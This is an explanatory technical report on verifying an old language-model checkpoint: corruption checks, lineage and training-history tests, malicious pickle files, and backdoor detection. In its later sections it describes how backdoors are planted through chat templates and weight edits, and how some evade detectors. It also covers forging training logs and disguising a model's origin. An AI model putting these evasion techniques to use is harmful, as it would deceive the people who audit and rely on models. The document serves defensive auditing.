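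In an April 2026 study, Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights by flipping chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU. When they tried each bit position in turn, only exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. In a longer test, they introduced a fault every 100 training steps on average. After 10,000 steps, the smallest model's loss was 3.61 instead of 3.50, and the largest model's was 3.34 instead of 3.26. The damaged models were about as good as healthy ones had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Real hardware fails far less often, and Altenbernd and colleagues present their fault rates as a stress test.

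*TrainSDC*, from August 2026, studies which faults cause lasting damage. Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in each selected value, at various places in two small models. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how strongly each word attends to the others, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Most other faults in the forward calculation caused a larger jump in the loss, which then faded.

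The researchers then trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model and corrupted ten values at almost every one of about 800 steps. The final weights differed from the fault-free ones by 0.69%, perplexity was 4 points higher, and loss was 0.017 higher. The increases in perplexity and loss imply a perplexity of around 230, which is typical of a model early in training, so perplexity rose by less than 2%. Their protective software recomputes queries and keys, monitors the other calculations and rescales the gradients. It removed nearly all of the difference and slowed training by 1.7% on this model and 6.8% on another. An analyst can't apply it to an existing checkpoint.

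A checkpoint corrupted during training is still the model the developer had, and any test of it measured those same weights. The corruption therefore doesn't affect a check of whether "step_40000" produced the 500 answers. It does matter to an analyst who wants to attribute the model's behaviour to its training data, or who repeats part of the training and finds that the weights don't match.

### Checking a file without a reference copy

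**Format and shape.** A file in the safetensors format, which many open models use, begins with a header that lists every array's number type, shape and position in the file. The analyst can use this to calculate the exact file length and detect even one missing byte at the end. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 array in bfloat16 should take 33,554,432 bytes. The list of arrays should also match the model's configuration. These checks don't examine the values, so they miss flipped bits, zero-filled endings and swapped rows and columns.

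**Non-finite values.** In bfloat16, infinity and "not a number" (NaN) have an exponent of eight ones. Searching for them takes seconds, and a healthy checkpoint should have none. However, the search misses any single-bit flip in a weight smaller than 1 in magnitude, because the exponent of such a weight has at least two zeros. A flip can turn a small weight into 5 × 10^36, which is still finite and passes the search. The search works better on the weights that rescale a layer's input, since these often lie between 1 and 2, where flipping the top exponent bit gives infinity or NaN.

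Checking for infinite or NaN values is a poor way to detect faulty processors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU and examined 600 million wrong outputs. Only 1% were infinite or NaN, about half were zero, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers.

If the optimizer state has survived, it is worth searching in the same way. Altenbernd and colleagues found that, without a cap on gradient size, a single corrupted gradient could make Adam's running average of squared gradients infinite, after which the affected weights stopped learning. A negative entry in that average also proves damage, because an average of squares can't be negative.

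The analyst computes the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and number of exact zeros in each array, then compares arrays that play the same role in different layers. A flipped top exponent bit shows up in the maximum even if it is the only fault in the model. A block of zeros raises the zero count but may barely change the standard deviation. One row of zeros out of 4,096 lowers the standard deviation by 0.01%, so it is worth computing the statistics by row and column as well.

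Tung and colleagues also found that wrong values tended to recur at regular spacings, such as every 8 or 16 positions. A file converted on a defective GPU might show this pattern, but in a checkpoint saved during training, later updates would probably blur it.

These statistics don't detect small changes spread over the whole model. If the 0.69% drift in *TrainSDC* were unrelated to the weights, it would change the standard deviation by only about 0.002%, far less than the differences between undamaged layers. Swapping rows and columns doesn't change any statistic computed over the whole array.

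An analyst can check the step 40,000 checkpoint for damage by comparing it with those from steps 39,000 and 41,000 of the same run. A step of Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.0001 a weight can move roughly 0.1 in 1,000 steps. A jump from 0.015625 to 0.25 is too large, even though 0.25 might look normal on its own. The comparison can't detect a flip of the lowest fraction bit, which changes the weight by 0.00012, about as much as a single step can.

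Neighbouring checkpoints can also help show when the damage occurred. A storage fault in "step_40000" will normally appear in that file alone, so the affected weight changes sharply there and is close to its earlier value in the next checkpoint. An error made during training carries over into the next checkpoint, because training continued from the wrong values. Several checkpoints may then be affected, and they can agree with one another even though all of them are wrong. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, estimate that a defective GPU whose errors show up in the loss once in 10,000 steps spoils ten or more checkpoints.

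**Loss on a fixed text.** Measuring the model's loss on the same few thousand words each time is the only one of these checks that tests whether the arrays work together. It exposes swapped rows and columns, randomly filled arrays and most extremely large weights, but it can miss moderate damage. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in training by 1% or 10%, and the loss at first moved by less than 5%. A shift of that size is easy to miss without a neighbouring checkpoint or a training record for comparison. A slightly high loss could also mean that the file is an undamaged checkpoint from an earlier step with the wrong name.

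A very bad loss may come from a fault in the software that runs the model rather than from a damaged file. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. The analyst's processor is less likely to be at fault, but the chance is not negligible. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about one chip in 1,000 in Google's fleet causes silent corruption. It makes sense to repeat the measurement with different software on a different machine before concluding that the weights are damaged.

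## Identifying a checkpoint and testing its claimed training history

A checkpoint can pass every check for damage and still hold the wrong model. Suppose "step_40000" is labeled as a checkpoint from the training run of a 7-billion-weight model, and the developer has published the finished model. Even without an old digest, the analyst can compare the two. Training leaves traces of its random starting point in the weights and traces of the training data's order in the model's predictions. These traces can show that two models are related. Showing that the file is the exact checkpoint on the label is much harder, and showing that the training went as claimed usually requires records made at the time.

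### Comparing the weights of two models

Two models trained from different random weights have internal parts that don't line up, even if they were trained on the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little and leaves most of their arrangement in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases a statistical test on this difference. Its null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models came from independent random starting weights. A model trained from its own random weights to imitate another model's answers therefore still counts as independent of it.

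The analyst needs to know how similar two unrelated models would look by chance. Training many new models would cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues make shuffled copies of an existing one. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit computes one number from the layer's input. Swapping two units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the model's answers unchanged. The random starting weights were equally likely to produce either arrangement, and common training methods such as Adam treat all positions alike. The same training procedure could therefore have produced any shuffled copy with the same probability as the original. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

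The test has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity score, such as the distance between the two models' weights with a minus sign in front.
2. Compute the score for the published model and "step_40000".
3. Shuffle the published model many times and compute each copy's score against "step_40000".
4. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (1 + number of copies)

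If the two models are unrelated, the original order of the units is no more likely to match than any other order. For example, 62 of 99 copies might be at least as similar as the original, which gives p = 0.63. If the models are related, their units line up in the original order and all the copies are much less similar, so p = 1/100 = 0.01. That is the lowest p possible with 99 copies, however closely the models are related, and reaching 0.001 takes 999 copies. This limit matters when the analyst tests many candidate models, because about one unrelated candidate in 100 will reach 0.01 by chance.

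The guarantee about the risk of a false match depends only on the model that the analyst shuffles, so it makes sense to shuffle the published model, whose training is better documented. The risk then stays at the stated level whatever someone did to "step_40000".

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. Using 99 shuffled copies, they got p-values between 0.26 and 0.98 when they compared Llama 2 with four models of separate origin, and exactly 0.01 for each of four models fine-tuned from it. The raw distance between models is a worse guide, because some related models lie further apart than some unrelated ones, as Xu and colleagues had found earlier. Shuffling probably helps because it puts the distances on a common scale.

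A faster version needs no copies. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other, using every unit once, and measures how well the pairing follows the original order. Statisticians know how this rank correlation behaves for random pairings, so the software can convert it directly into a p-value. It does this for each layer and combines the L results by Fisher's method:

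X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

Under the null hypothesis, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Three layers with p = 0.05 each give a combined p-value of about 0.006, and these models have 32 layers. The combined p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs, often below the smallest number the software could represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on 750 billion further tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

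In an old archive, a checkpoint is most likely to be confused with one from another run by the same developer. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, but with different starting weights and a different data order. They compared the two models at four points in training, using four versions of the test. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is not unusual for that many comparisons. The test can therefore distinguish "step_40000" from step 40,000 of such a sibling run, but not if the developer started both runs from the same random weights.

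### Disguised and pruned models

Someone can hide a model's origin by shuffling its hidden units. The model's outputs stay the same, but its units no longer line up with those of the model it came from, so the p-value looks like that of an unrelated model. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence of a separate origin if somebody had a reason to disguise the file.

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that still works after a model's hidden units have been shuffled. In many current language models, each hidden unit computes two intermediate values, called the gate and the up projection, and multiplies them. A shuffle has to move both together or the model breaks. The analyst runs the same text through both models, pairs their units separately by gate values and by up values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They agree if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, whatever the shuffle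 was, but there is no reason for them to agree if the models are unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that no disguise can separate the two pairings, so the results are not exact p-values. In practice, though, they behaved like p-values, spreading almost evenly between 0 and 1 across the 141 unrelated pairs, and they were practically zero for related pairs. The researchers also took a descendant of Llama 2 and replaced the block of hidden units in one layer with a block twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the old one. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers, and the test detected the relation in the replaced layer every time.

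Because this version compares units by what they compute, it also works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning, or removing parts of, Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues tested all 896 combinations of the large model's 32 layers and the small model's 28, counting p-values below 0.0001 as matches. Chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches at that cut-off. The matches suggest which layers Meta kept. In the first layer, the 8,192 surviving units came from throughout the original 14,336. An analyst who suspects that a checkpoint was assembled from two models could test it layer by layer in the same way.

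### Tests that need only a model's outputs

The developer may offer the finished model only as an online service, so an examiner can't compare weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the models' answers instead. The tester gives the same short random prompts, leaving out those with an obvious continuation, to the suspected parent, the suspected descendant and several controls, which are unrelated models of a similar kind. The tester then counts how often the parent and each control produce the same next token as the suspected descendant, and accepts a relation only if the suspected parent does so significantly more often than every control.

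Suppose the finished model agrees with "step_40000" on 50% of prompts and the closest control agrees with it on 40%. If the analyst treats the two rates as separate samples, this gap has a p-value of about 0.08 with 100 prompts and less than 0.001 with 500. Sending 500 prompts to the two models and ten controls takes only 6,000 answers of one token each. If the service adds randomness to its answers, the analyst has to repeat each prompt to find the most likely token.

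Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Of the relations it reported, 5–10% were false (90–95% precision), and it missed 10–20% of the real ones (80–90% recall). These figures apply only if nobody tried to hide a relation.

They may also overstate how well the method would work in a case like the archive's. Models trained on similar data give similar answers even if neither comes from the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that such models can resemble each other more than real descendants resemble their parents. Zhu and colleagues saw the same problem when they compared output probabilities. CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two unrelated models were. The controls should include a sibling run on the developer's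 own data if one is available. The method could also miss a real relationship, because the finished model may have trained for so long after step 40,000 that little of the similarity remains.

### Using the order of the training data

A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows through the new. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the word because a language model retains recent training examples best but keeps faint traces of earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model can't reflect the order produced by one particular shuffle, even if it trained on the same texts.

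To run the test, the analyst needs the order of the training examples and the probability that the suspect model gives to each example's text. The analyst takes a random sample of n examples and computes the rank correlation ρ between probability and position in training. For small correlations, the test statistic is approximately

t ≈ ρ × √n

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 examples give t = 1 and a p-value of 0.16. With 100,000 examples, p falls to 0.0008, and with a million it falls to about 10^-23. Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting the score of an unrelated reference model removes much of that noise and cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

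Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose training data is public. The p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. In three of the weakest results, the fine-tuning that obscured the model's origin had also made the model much worse at predicting the original training text.

This test needs far more tokens than comparing next tokens does. The appendix gives 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for each Pythia test, or 6.4 million tokens. The main text gives only 100,000 tokens, so the higher figure is safer for planning. The test needs even more tokens if the model trained for a long time after seeing the data in question. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the tested pass through the data, and the researchers needed 256 million tokens to get a p-value below 10^-4. The method also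 works with a service that returns only text, because the analyst can estimate the probabilities from its answers.

The same experiments exposed a mislabelled checkpoint that researchers commonly use to study training. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped trained on a version of the dataset without duplicate texts. Its predictions correlated clearly with the order of the texts in the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10^-60), but not with their order in the version without them (p = 0.91). An earlier release of the same model matched its documentation, so the error, which a digest check would not have caught, probably affects only the later release.

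### Why a relation does not identify the file

All checkpoints of a run share the same starting weights. If "step_40000" really holds step 4,000, or if someone fine-tuned the checkpoint last year to plant a backdoor, the test on weights will still detect that it is related to the finished model. The size of the p-value doesn't show how closely two models are related, because Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion extra tokens, reached the same numerical floor as much closer relatives. Zhu and colleagues add that their test can't distinguish a parent and its descendant from two descendants of a common ancestor.

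Traces of the order of early training data don't establish the step number either, because later checkpoints retain them. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a Pythia checkpoint from step 140,000 against the data the model had seen before step 70,000 and got a p-value of about 10^-66.

Other checkpoints from the same run are more useful here if their dates come from an outside record, such as an old repository entry. Weights generally move further from their earlier values as training continues. Suppose the analyst has dated checkpoints from steps 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000. A checkpoint that is really from step 40,000 should be closer to the last two than to the first, while one from step 4,000 mislabeled as 40,000 would probably be closest to the step 10,000 checkpoint. The distances among the dated checkpoints show how fast the weights were moving, which varies with the learning rate. Without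 outside dates, the distances could look right even if the whole series were mislabeled, for example if every directory name were 1,000 steps too high.

Distances are a poor way to find small changes. If the true step 40,000 is 10 units from each of its neighbours, and someone's fine-tuning moved it 3 units in an unrelated direction, the distance to each neighbour becomes

√(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4

An increase of 4% could easily be mistaken for normal variation. Comparing the arrays one by one is more likely to detect the fine-tuning if it changed only a few of them.

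The training data offers a finer check on the step number. On a first pass through the data, a checkpoint from step 40,000 has just trained on the batches from steps 39,001 to 40,000 but not on those from steps 40,001 to 41,000. Because the developer shuffled the data, the two groups should otherwise be about equally hard to predict. The real checkpoint should therefore predict the first group slightly better, whereas a checkpoint from step 41,000 should do better on the second, which it trained on more recently. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe earlier methods that rely on this temporary memory, but object that a model can show memory of every declared batch in the right order and still have trained on undeclared data in between.

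### Recomputing part of the training

An analyst who has the checkpoint from step 39,000, with its optimizer state, and the next thousand batches can repeat the training and see whether it produces "step_40000". This directly tests the claimed history and would expose undeclared data in those thousand steps. In 2021, Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, a procedure based on this idea. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and logs the data used between them. A checker later picks some segments, restores the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

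The two will rarely be identical, because graphics processors often add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding makes the order matter. For example, the bfloat16 format can't represent 257, so 256 plus 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Such differences are usually much smaller, but they grow over many steps, so the checker has to accept any result within a tolerance.

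Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the error of a segment as

e = ‖recomputed end − saved end‖ / ‖recomputed end − start‖

where the bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 means that the saved end is off by as much as the segment moved the weights. They repeated segments of honest runs and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw. For a small image classifier, whose calculations were not exactly repeatable on their hardware, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 between runs. At 0.84, a segment passes even if it misses the saved end by most of the distance it was supposed to cover.

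A forger can exploit this because a false checkpoint only has to be near the recomputed one. Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers found ways to construct logs that pass proof-of-learning with less computation than honest training requires. A successful re-run is therefore only moderate evidence if the log could have been made after the fact.

Storage is another obstacle. For the 7-billion-weight model, each checkpoint with its optimizer state takes 70 gigabytes. Saving one every 100 steps up to step 40,000 would take 28 terabytes.

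### Commitments during training: SciCheck

SciCheck reduces the storage needed and makes it harder to write the log after the fact. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the trainer publishes the root of a Merkle tree over that epoch's checkpoints. A random draw then selects the training segments that the checker will repeat. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the experiments.

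If someone invented a share s of the segments and the checker repeats k segments, the fraud passes with a probability of at most (1 − s)^k, the same formula as for comparing random blocks of a file. When the checker repeats 10 segments, a run that is 10% invented should pass up to 35% of the time, and one that is 30% invented up to 3%. Lowering the 35% limit to 5% takes 29 repeated segments. In tests with 10 repeated segments, Nguyen and colleagues measured pass rates of 31–49% and 2–4% for these two kinds of run. Runs in which they had tampered with every step, by reversing part of each gradient or corrupting the training data, never passed.

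One invented run passed because of the wide tolerance. The checker had sampled a segment in which the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps. The segment's error was 0.58, below the run's limit of 0.65.

SciCheck also screens each run with statistics on the gradients, such as their size and direction, but this added little. None of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried caught a trainer who copied statistics from a genuine part of the run. Only rerunning the segments revealed the fabrication.

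Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mainly because the checker trains a complete reference model to set the limits. The models had at most 500,000 weights, and the researchers did not test forgeries designed to survive a re-run. The protocol would catch a trainer who tampers with just one segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor, only 1.5–12% of the time. It also doesn't yet require each segment to start where the previous one ended, or the last to end at the submitted model, so someone could commit to one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues say that comparing the hashes at the ends of successive segments would fix this.

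### Commitments during training: Training Witnesses

Training Witnesses records every weight update instead of saving frequent checkpoints. Before and after each update, it computes a sketch, a short summary made by projecting each weight matrix onto a fixed set of directions and hashing the result. It adds these sketches to a signed chain of records, along with hashes of the optimizer state and the training batch. A random draw made after this step determines whether the software immediately repeats the update. In the experiments, it repeated about 1% of updates.

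Repeating the update immediately, with the same compiled program on the same machine, avoids much of the hardware problem. The checker then only has to verify the record, without repeating any training. If a trainer makes m false updates, the chance that the draw misses all of them is 0.99^m, which is about 5% for 300 false updates but 99% for a single one. Swapping the weights between two updates is riskier for the trainer, because the sketch after one update has to match the sketch before the next. Liu and Sharma found that, on a model with 100 million weights, the sketch detected random changes to the weights almost every time. It also detected the altered models they had optimised to evade it.

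The checker can also use the record to determine whether a checkpoint belongs to the run, by computing the file's sketch and looking for it in the chain. If the trainer released the checkpoint through the system, the chain also contains a hash of all its weights. An analyst could then establish that "step_40000" is step 40,000 of the recorded run, which lineage tests cannot do. Converting the file to a less precise format would prevent a match, as it would with a digest.

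On a model with 2 billion weights, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. That makes it far more practical than SciCheck, though the largest models are much bigger than the one tested. The system also requires more trust, because the developer controls the computer that produces the record. A scrambled program signs the entries, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program. Their formal proof relies on a stronger cryptographic method for the program, which they replaced in practice to save time.

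### When nobody committed anything during training

Neither SciCheck nor Training Witnesses can help with the example archive, which has no commitments from its training. The other methods still work to the extent that the necessary material survives:

| Method | What the analyst needs besides "step_40000" | Without commitments from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independence test on weights | Weights of a model from the claimed run | Works |
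| Provenance test on outputs | Access to such a model and to suitable controls | Works, with more errors |
| Palimpsestic test | Order of at least part of the training data | Works if the order is trustworthy |
| Distances to neighbours | Dated checkpoints from the same run | Works if their dates have an outside anchor |
| Repeating a segment | Earlier checkpoint with optimizer state, batches, code | Works, but someone may have forged the log later |
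| SciCheck, Training Witnesses | Commitments published during the run | Fails |

The claimed data order could also be forged. The palimpsestic test gives exact p-values only if the order came from a random shuffle before training. Someone who has the checkpoint could measure how well it predicts each training text, sort the texts by the result and present the list as the original order. The correlation would then be nearly perfect. Real correlations rarely exceed 0.1, so this forgery would be easy to spot, but a forger could add enough noise to the order to make the correlation look normal.

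Rebuilding the order from the developer's data-loading code and random seed is safer, if an old repository still has them, because a forger would find it much harder to produce a seed that generates a convenient order for millions of texts. A developer who doesn't want to release the whole dataset could disclose the order of one part. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest the Wikipedia articles, which an outside analyst can obtain independently.

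## Deliberate changes hidden in a checkpoint

Suppose someone took "step_40000" in 2025, fine-tuned it to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and saved it under the same name. The lineage tests would still connect it to the right training run, and its answers to ordinary questions might barely change. A tamperer can also leave the weights alone and add code that runs when the file loads, or edit a companion file such as the chat template. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for code in model files and calls behaviour hidden in the weights a subtler problem. An analyst can read code or a template, but can't tell what a model will do by reading its 7 billion weights.

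### Code that runs when a file loads

Pickle files can run code when loaded because they consist of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into those that import a function, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. Harmless files use these instructions to rebuild their arrays, but a malicious file can use them to import and call a function that passes commands to the operating system.

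Safetensors and GGUF, another common format, store data in a fixed layout, so loading the weights doesn't execute anything from the file. However, a model directory may also contain Python scripts for an unusual architecture, which some loading software will run if the user allows it. The format also doesn't affect how the weights behave, so converting a pickle checkpoint to safetensors preserves any backdoor in them. It is best to convert on an isolated machine, since Meiklejohn and colleagues report attacks on the services that convert models for users.

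Pickle is still common, and an old archive is even more likely to contain it than a new one. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. They then tried three existing scanners, which inspect a file without loading it, on 706 harmless files and on some prepared attacks. One kind of attack refers to a dangerous function by a number instead of its name:

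| Scanner | Share of all files it could scan | False alarms on harmless files | Attacks that hide the function's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% | Missed all |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% | Flagged all |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% | Could not scan them |

None of the three scanners could scan a further set of attacks, which exploit differences between how a scanner and a machine-learning framework find the pickle data inside a packaged file. An analyst should therefore treat a "could not scan" result as inconclusive. A warning is also weak evidence that a file is harmful. Hugging Face's scan had labelled 21 of the 706 files unsafe, and Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as harmless.

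Their own scanner, DITTO, simulates the loading process without executing the dangerous steps, then analyses what each imported function is used for. On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it missed no attack and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless files. Those figures are much better, but 92 files is a small sample. A scanner with a true miss rate of 3.2% would still have about a 5% chance (0.968^92) of catching all 92. The data therefore can't rule out a 3% miss rate for attacks like the ones tested, and they set no limit on the miss rate for new kinds of attack. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% produces about seven false alarms for every real find. That would burden a public site, but a person with one archive can look into every warning.

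Another option is a restricted loader, which permits only a fixed list of operations and stops if the file contains any others. PyTorch has one. In a test cited by Qin and colleagues, a similar tool, PickleBall, blocked 51 of 252 harmless models. A blocked load is a reason to examine the file on an isolated machine, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

### Chat templates and other companion files

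A GGUF file stores the chat template as text in its metadata, next to the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that software loads this text automatically and that anyone can change it with standard file-editing tools. Such an edit changes the file's digest but leaves the weights unchanged.

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to the template of Qwen2.5-7B that took effect only if the user's message contained a trigger. On ordinary tasks, the altered system made the same decisions as the original, and 13% of the outputs from each were harmful, meaning that they broke a policy or revealed a secret. On 58 prompts with the trigger, 86% of the altered system's outputs were harmful.

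Templates are usually short enough to check by hand:

1. Extract the template from every place where it occurs, including the tokenizer configuration, any separate template file and the GGUF metadata. The copies may differ, and the analyst needs to know which one the software used.
2. Compare each copy with the developer's published template from the same period.
3. Look for sentences addressed to the model, and for conditions that depend on the wording of a message. Ordinary templates mostly branch on who is speaking or whether tools are available. Some also search the model's earlier messages in order to cut out its reasoning, which is harmless. A branch that depends on a particular word from the user needs an explanation.
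4. Format a few test conversations and compare the resulting text with the messages that went in. Any added sentence will be visible, unless it appears only with a trigger.

The same comparison works for the configuration and tokenizer files. If no published version survives, the analyst can still read the template, but may not be able to tell whether the developer wrote an unusual line.

### Altered weights when a reference copy exists

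An exact reference copy of step 40,000 makes changes easy to detect, because any difference between the arrays needs an explanation. The pattern of differences can help provide one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites TrojFM, an attack that changes only the trigger's rows in the table that maps tokens to numbers and that succeeded 93.5–98.3% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Comparing the altered model with the reference copy would show a few changed rows and no other differences, and the row numbers would identify the trigger's tokens.

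More often, the available reference is only a relative of the suspect model, such as the base model from which someone fine-tuned it. Almost every weight then differs for legitimate reasons. Khilar's method looks for a trigger among these differences without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. For two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for a handful of harmless fine-tunes and converts each token's score into

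z = (suspect's score − average harmless score) / standard deviation of the harmless scores

The token with the highest z is the method's candidate. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with the user's wrong answers. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the test triggers. The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were tested on two models with well under a billion weights. A version that corrects for differences in training recipes flagged none of six harmless models, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, by the same calculation as for DITTO.

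Khilar also planted backdoors using training that penalized the method's own score, and the method failed on all eight resulting models. The backdoors worked as well as before, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. A clean result is therefore little evidence against a backdoor if the tamperer could have known about the check. It's also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

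For the example archive, an analyst might use the step 39,000 checkpoint as the base and other 1,000-step stretches of the same run as the harmless comparisons. Khilar tested fine-tuned models, not stretches of ordinary training, so the analyst would first need to test this approach on checkpoints of known origin.

Another approach compares activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute while it reads a text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden part. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations still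 differ. For one backdoor, which produced a Voldemort quote when users gushed about Harry Potter, the prompts near the top of the ranking pointed to Harry Potter as the subject.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models, among others, using 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first. With the simpler of their two distance measures, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The method can therefore suggest where an investigator might look, but it doesn't establish whether a model has a backdoor. The test prompts also included a few hand-chosen groups close to the triggers, which helped the method, although the researchers argue that any large collection would contain similar groups.

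Haselhorst and colleagues report that a tamperer who trained the suspect model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This is more encouraging than Khilar's result, but it covers only one way of hiding a backdoor. The method also works only if the trusted model is clean. If someone planted the backdoor at step 20,000, the developer's finished model may have it too, which would make it a poor reference.

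### Searching for an unknown trigger

Without a trusted relative, the analyst has to find the trigger using the suspect model alone. The best-tested scanner for this is Microsoft's. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner exploits this in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
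2. Collect fragments of text that recur in the outputs, since these may contain the trigger.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and unlike the normal answer, and the model pays little attention to the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

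The test covered 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion weights each. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of them, or 88%. It caught all 12 models based on Phi-4-mini but only four of the six based on a small Qwen model. The other six backdoors made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five of those. It flagged none of the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

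The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single vertical bar from a longer trigger did so. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a tamperer could train a model to respond only to the full phrase, and that their work mainly covers fixed phrases, not triggers that depend on meaning or context. They also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on examples that the models could memorise. A backdoor can work even when the model shows little sign of memorisation. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models.

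The last step assumes that the backdoor produces either fixed outputs or insecure code. It uses a different measure for each, so a backdoor that makes a model subtly worse at arithmetic would need another measure. The first step may not work on "step_40000", because a checkpoint from the middle of the main training run may never have been trained on chat markers.

Other scanners have weaker evidence. The one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models in its initial test, but also labelled all five clean models "suspicious". A warning from it would therefore be almost no evidence of a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts in the hope that the model will produce its own trigger. Across six models this worked in 2.16% of iterations, with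 two false alarms in 1,185 iterations on clean models. At the 2.16% rate, about 140 iterations would give a 95% chance of success, but results varied widely. The rate was 7% for one model, while another experiment found nothing in 200 iterations.

Triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt that implies a certain year, are harder still to find. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knows what a backdoor does and tried to recover its trigger from the model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

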